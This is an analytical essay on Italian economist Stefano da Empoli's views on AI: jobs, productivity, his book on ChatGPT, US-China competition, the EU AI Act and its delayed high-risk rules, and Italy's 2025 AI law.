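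In I-Com's *Il digitale che vogliamo* (2023), da Empoli complained that Italy, unlike most EU countries, still had no real AI strategy, which would need an adequate time frame, its own resources and a body to oversee it. The 2020 document had all three on paper, with a five-year target, a sum of money and an interministerial committee, but setting a target does not put money in the budget. His complaint is therefore fair only as a judgement on what governments did afterwards. The next plan, the *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* (2024) from AgID, the government's digital agency, has separate chapters on enterprises and training, so it still covered his two main concerns.

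### Two claims from 2019

In the 2019 interview, da Empoli said that he did not expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, although workers without new skills risked being left out. The following summer, he explained to the senators that machines would take over particular tasks more often than whole jobs, and that people would work better with a machine's help. He accepted that jobs made up largely of such tasks could suffer. Italy is a poor place to test his prediction because so few of its firms were using AI in 2024.

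Even if total employment stayed stable, many workers could be worse off, since someone who moves to a worse job still counts as employed. MISE's experts were more worried about the quality of work than the number of jobs. They warned that algorithms for hiring and monitoring workers often led to discrimination and worse conditions.

His other claim has held up poorly. He advised young people to rely on lateral thinking, "which machines are not able to do", and said that extreme specialisation would stop being worthwhile. Lateral thinking means solving a problem by an unexpected route, often by dropping a common assumption. Yet AlphaTensor, a system that DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2022, found ways of multiplying certain matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps than any known method. By 2026, AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.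 Original ideas are still valuable, but young people can no longer assume that machines won't have them.

In 2020, da Empoli told the senators that every degree course should include some AI, because lawyers, doctors and journalists would all need to know how to query AI systems and interpret their output. He thought the main obstacle was rigid university curricula, more than cost. The government adopted the idea that September for both science and non-science degrees, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

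## His press columns, his book on ChatGPT and his view of the EU AI Act

Da Empoli also comments on AI in the press. According to I-Com, his "opinions and analysis" have featured in Il Foglio, Il Sole 24 Ore and the Italian edition of the Huffington Post, which could mean signed columns, interviews or both. Signed pieces on AI from 2025 or 2026 are hard to trace, so it is unclear how often he writes for them.

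The coverage of his think tank's studies is easier to follow. For the June 2025 study of AI in small firms, I-Com collected 25 items from newspapers, websites and news agencies. Five of the headlines featured the €1,300 billion estimate, the least reliable number in the study. La Stampa and the trade site Impresa City both said the study's figure for AI use was for "medium-sized and large" firms, but it covers every firm with ten or more workers. Because they made the same mistake, both were probably working from one press release.

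### False fears and real risks

His main work on generative AI is *L'economia di ChatGPT. Tra false paure e veri rischi* ("The economics of ChatGPT: between false fears and real risks"). Bocconi University's press, Egea, published it in 2023. MCC Feszt, a Hungarian festival, announced in 2024 that an English edition would follow in early 2025, but there is no clear sign that it has appeared.

In *AI?*, a late 2023 Bocconi University interview about the book, da Empoli argues against people who overestimate AI "beyond all limits" and so imagine machines replacing humans, with catastrophic results. He also argues against those who seize on every chatbot mistake and treat the technology as trivial. He would rather start by asking what questions people can usefully put to generative AI and what kind of answers they can expect. ChatGPT let anyone put questions to such systems, where previously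 mainly scientists and other experts had done so, and he expected the consequences to be "extremely far-reaching".

Da Empoli calls it a false fear that machines will replace humanity, because he thinks the fear rests on an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. That reason was stronger in 2023 than it is after the mathematical proofs of 2026. A sceptic can still argue that very capable systems will stay under human control, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. People could also use machines of limited ability to do serious harm, such as a cyberattack.

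The risks da Empoli takes seriously come from ordinary use. *Innovare con Intelligenza* (da Empoli, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for companies and public bodies, groups them under ethics, privacy, security and the wider social effects of decisions that people make with AI's help. He also gave a talk on jobs, based on the book, at the national engineers' council. In I-Com's announcement, *Tecnopolis. Le macchine sono nemiche del lavoro?* (2024), the organisers look for a middle way between the "apocalyptic" and the "integrated", Umberto Eco's labels for pessimists and optimists about mass culture.

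He appears to have published very little on severe risks from the most advanced models, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. *The Digital Omnibus* (Caramitti and da Empoli, 2026) describes the safety duties that the AI Act places on makers of the most powerful models, but does not discuss whether those duties are enough.

### Productivity and speed

Da Empoli judges generative AI mainly by its effect on productivity, or how much an economy produces for the work it puts in. He accepts that people can argue about social costs, distribution and sustainability, but he thinks an efficient economy still depends on productivity and that Italy's decline over thirty years is closely linked to stagnant productivity.

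Suppose a clerk in a small firm spends a fifth of the week writing quotes for customers, and a chatbot halves that time. The firm gains only if the clerk has something useful to do with the tenth of the week this frees. This is why da Empoli thinks that, although everyone will try generative AI, only the firms quickest to rethink how they work will benefit much.

Da Empoli expected AI to have an impact faster than electricity or information technology did, because it requires no huge investment in infrastructure. That is true for firms that use AI, but hardly for those that build data centres. American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to get most of their power from electric motors. In Italy, the share of firms using AI rose by more than half in 2024. By 2025, 16% of Italian SMEs used at least one AI technology, compared with 19% in the EU as a whole, according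 to Eurostat figures in Caramitti and da Empoli. So he seems to have been right about the speed, and Italy has closed much of the gap with the rest of Europe, although a firm counts as a user even if it has only tried one tool without reorganising its work.

His optimism about small firms is harder to support. He argued that cultural change is easier in simple organisations where few people make decisions, and that family owners tend to think long-term. Yet 53% of large Italian companies used AI in 2025, more than three times the share among SMEs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a large company counts as a user even if only one department uses one tool. Still, if small firms changed more easily, the gap should be smaller.

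When the interviewer objected that Italian owners are ageing and that most small firms have poor managers, da Empoli agreed. He said this was why the book ends by proposing public money to help firms assess their technological readiness and compare themselves with others in their industry before they invest in technology or training. Much of the public money for technology then came from Next Generation EU, the EU's recovery fund, and he thought better preparation would make it go further.

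This is one of his more practical ideas. An assessment costs far less than a software subsidy, and it could stop a firm from buying something it cannot use. It would do less about poor management, since a weak manager can ignore a bad score. The government could test it on a few hundred randomly chosen firms and see whether they invested better than the rest.

### Two forecasts from 2023

Da Empoli thought generative AI would favour the United States over China. Chinese censors control the data that goes into models, which limits what a chatbot can produce, and most of the text on the internet is in English. The United States and its allies, especially Taiwan, also controlled the supply of the most advanced chips. He made an exception for software code, where censorship matters less. He also thought China's looser approach to privacy would help companies outside generative AI whose products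 rely on personal data.

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that cast doubt on this picture. Bruegel's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025) covers the company's claim that it matched OpenAI with far less money and without the best chips. Pajot (2025) was more cautious in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, describing the model as a significant optimisation of existing technology and noting doubts about the company's figures.

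By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American models. Some American companies use them. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Language was the weakest of his reasons, because a Chinese company can collect English text from the internet much as an American one can. Censorship has mattered less than he expected, partly because of the exception he made himself. A model that avoids questions about Tiananmen Square can still write software, which has become one of the main uses of generative AI. His point about chips has held up better, since the leading models are still American, though there are other possible reasons for that. When he presented the book in January 2024, I-Com described the American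 lead over China as "clear", but the lead has since become much narrower.

For the small Italian firms he wants to help, this is better than what he predicted. More suppliers mean lower prices, and a firm that can download a model depends less on any one company.

He also forecast that generative AI, which he said made up a fifth of the AI market in 2023, would "never exceed a third", based on growth estimates for the decade. At a third, generative AI would be half the size of the rest of the market, up from a quarter in 2023. To get there by 2030, it would need to grow only about 10% a year faster than the rest, a small margin for the part of the industry that has attracted most of the attention and money since ChatGPT.

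The forecast therefore looks too low, but it is hard to test. When a bank replaces its old fraud detector with one built on a language model, an analyst could put the new system in either category, and the distinction means less as such replacements become more common.

### From regulating uses to regulating models

Da Empoli's criticism of the AI Act begins with how the European Commission designed it. The 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have strict duties, because hiring was on the list of high-risk uses, while a company using similar techniques in a video game would have almost none. The draft had no rules for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models don't fit clearly into a law that sorts AI by use, because someone can use GPT-4 to screen applicants or to write a birthday poem.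 Legislators had to work out rules for these models after the negotiations had begun.

Meanwhile, the United States was acting through an executive order and agreements with companies, and promoting this approach through the G7. Da Empoli warned that if the EU now regulated the models too rigidly, it would slow innovation and hurt its own companies in international markets. France, Germany and Italy took a similar view in November 2023 and wanted codes of conduct for the models. Looser rules also suited Google, which makes such models and has been an I-Com partner.

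Da Empoli argued that Europe turned to regulation because national governments fiercely defend their control of industrial policy, which makes it easier for officials in Brussels to regulate an industry than to build one. This is close to a public choice argument, since it explains the policy by what the officials have the power to do. They had also had a great success with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which other countries and multinationals adopted. Many in Brussels expected that regulating AI first would produce the same result, known as the Brussels Effect.

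The Brussels Effect can work through governments that copy an EU law or through companies that apply it everywhere because one product is cheaper than two. The second route should be fairly strong for foundation models, because training a large model costs so much that no company wants to train a separate one for Europe. But a company could release its model later in Europe or leave out some features there, in which case the rules would disadvantage Europeans without spreading abroad.

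Da Empoli discussed the book in January 2024 with Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI. By then the negotiators had agreed on binding duties for the models, as Parliament had wanted.

The case for those duties is based on the kind of economics da Empoli teaches. A small Italian firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has never seen the training data and cannot test the model properly. If the law regulates only the use, the small firm has to answer for faults that only the model's maker can find or fix. Binding rules shift part of that work to the maker, which has the information, whereas a maker can abandon a voluntary code once it becomes inconvenient. A government can drop its own policy just as easily, as President Trump did when he revoked the American executive order in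 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

The final rules are lighter than he had feared. As Caramitti and da Empoli explain, every maker of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open models are generally exempt from the first two duties. Only makers of models that pose "systemic" risks have further duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. One criterion for systemic risk is training with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which very few European companies can afford. The duty to inform other firms helps Italian SMEs, almost all of which use models rather than make them.

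His warning about rigid rules applies better to the Act's high-risk uses, where a small software company can face the full set of duties itself. The Commission's original plan included the rules for these uses, and the EU has since postponed them.

The Brussels Effect has been weaker for AI than for privacy. South Korea has an AI law with extra duties for high-impact uses, but the United States has not followed the EU. Other governments also have less reason to copy rules that the EU has put off.

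### The delay to the high-risk rules

The Act's first provisions, including its bans on certain practices, began to apply in February 2025. At the time, Il Foglio reported that the Act still needed about 60 measures. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk rules depended heavily on technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply, and these standards were late.

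The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The member states had agreed their negotiating position by 13 March, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). They reached a provisional deal with Parliament on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Semplificazione dell'attuazione di regole armonizzate sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). In the final regulation, published by the Council of the EU, the legislators cite the delay in preparing the standards.

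According to Ferrari (2026), the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The amendments also prohibit more practices. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) advise companies to keep identifying and classifying their AI systems without delay.

Da Empoli discusses these changes most fully in a paper he wrote with Alessio Caramitti in February 2026, before the deal. It is more balanced than his 2023 interview, partly because I-Com intended it to start a discussion. Da Empoli and Caramitti cite estimates that the GDPR costs smaller firms up to €500,000 a year, but add that it is hard to separate waste from the cost of protecting people's data. They compare the GDPR to a law protecting marine life, since nobody expects fishing to earn as much once such a law is in place.

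They take a firmer position on duplicated paperwork. After a single cyberattack, a company may have to report under four EU laws, one requiring a first warning within 24 hours and another a notice within 72 hours. The Commission's plan for a single reporting point has wide support and would remove little protection.

His columns on AI mostly set out other people's arguments. The consumer organisation BEUC called the package deregulation and said it would mainly benefit large foreign technology companies. The German machinery makers' association VDMA wanted it to go further, because a machine with low-risk AI can fall under both the AI Act and the existing machinery rules. Da Empoli had raised a similar concern with Italian senators in 2020.

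The EU's data protection authorities objected more specifically to the Commission's plan to drop a registration duty. Under the original Act, a company that decides its own system is not high-risk, even though it is in a listed area, must still enter it in a public register. The authorities said the savings from dropping this duty were negligible compared with the risks. They have a good case, because without the register nobody outside the company would know there was a decision to check.

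The paper leaves open whether delaying the high-risk rules would help companies or create new uncertainty. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, with a final deadline. A fixed date in December 2027 is easier to plan for. But companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and may wait longer next time. In the *Rapporto del Comitato sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), a report for Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, Andrea Renda writes of the Act's "crisis phase" and asks whether the Act will ever be complete.

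The paper also includes a Eurostat survey of EU companies that had considered AI but did not use it. Some 71% said they lacked expertise and 53% were unclear about the legal consequences, while only 33% thought the costs were too high. This supports da Empoli's old view that a lack of skills is the first obstacle, and suggests that unclear law is a serious one too. The Commission had proposed encouraging companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, rather than requiring them to. Surprisingly, given da Empoli's views on skills, the paper records this change without comment.

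### Italy's own AI law

Italy passed its own AI law, number 132, in September 2025. According to Sandonnini's *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025* (2025), it took effect on 10 October and includes new criminal and civil liabilities, protection against deepfakes and training for professionals. Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025) calls it the first national AI law in the EU. An Il Foglio headline suggested that Italy, in trying to catch up with Europe, had perhaps overtaken it.

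Article 5 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) requires public authorities to promote AI to raise productivity and to support an economy made up mainly of micro, small and medium-sized firms. This is close to what da Empoli has argued since 2019, though no comment by him on the law is readily available.

When I-Com presented its study of small firms in June 2025, Federico Mollicone said that the bill would provide €1 billion and put Italy among Europe's leading investors in AI. The law allows the state to spend up to that amount on stakes in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and related technologies. In da Empoli's terms, most of that money would go to developers, while the law offers only a statement of principle to the small firms that have to adopt AI.
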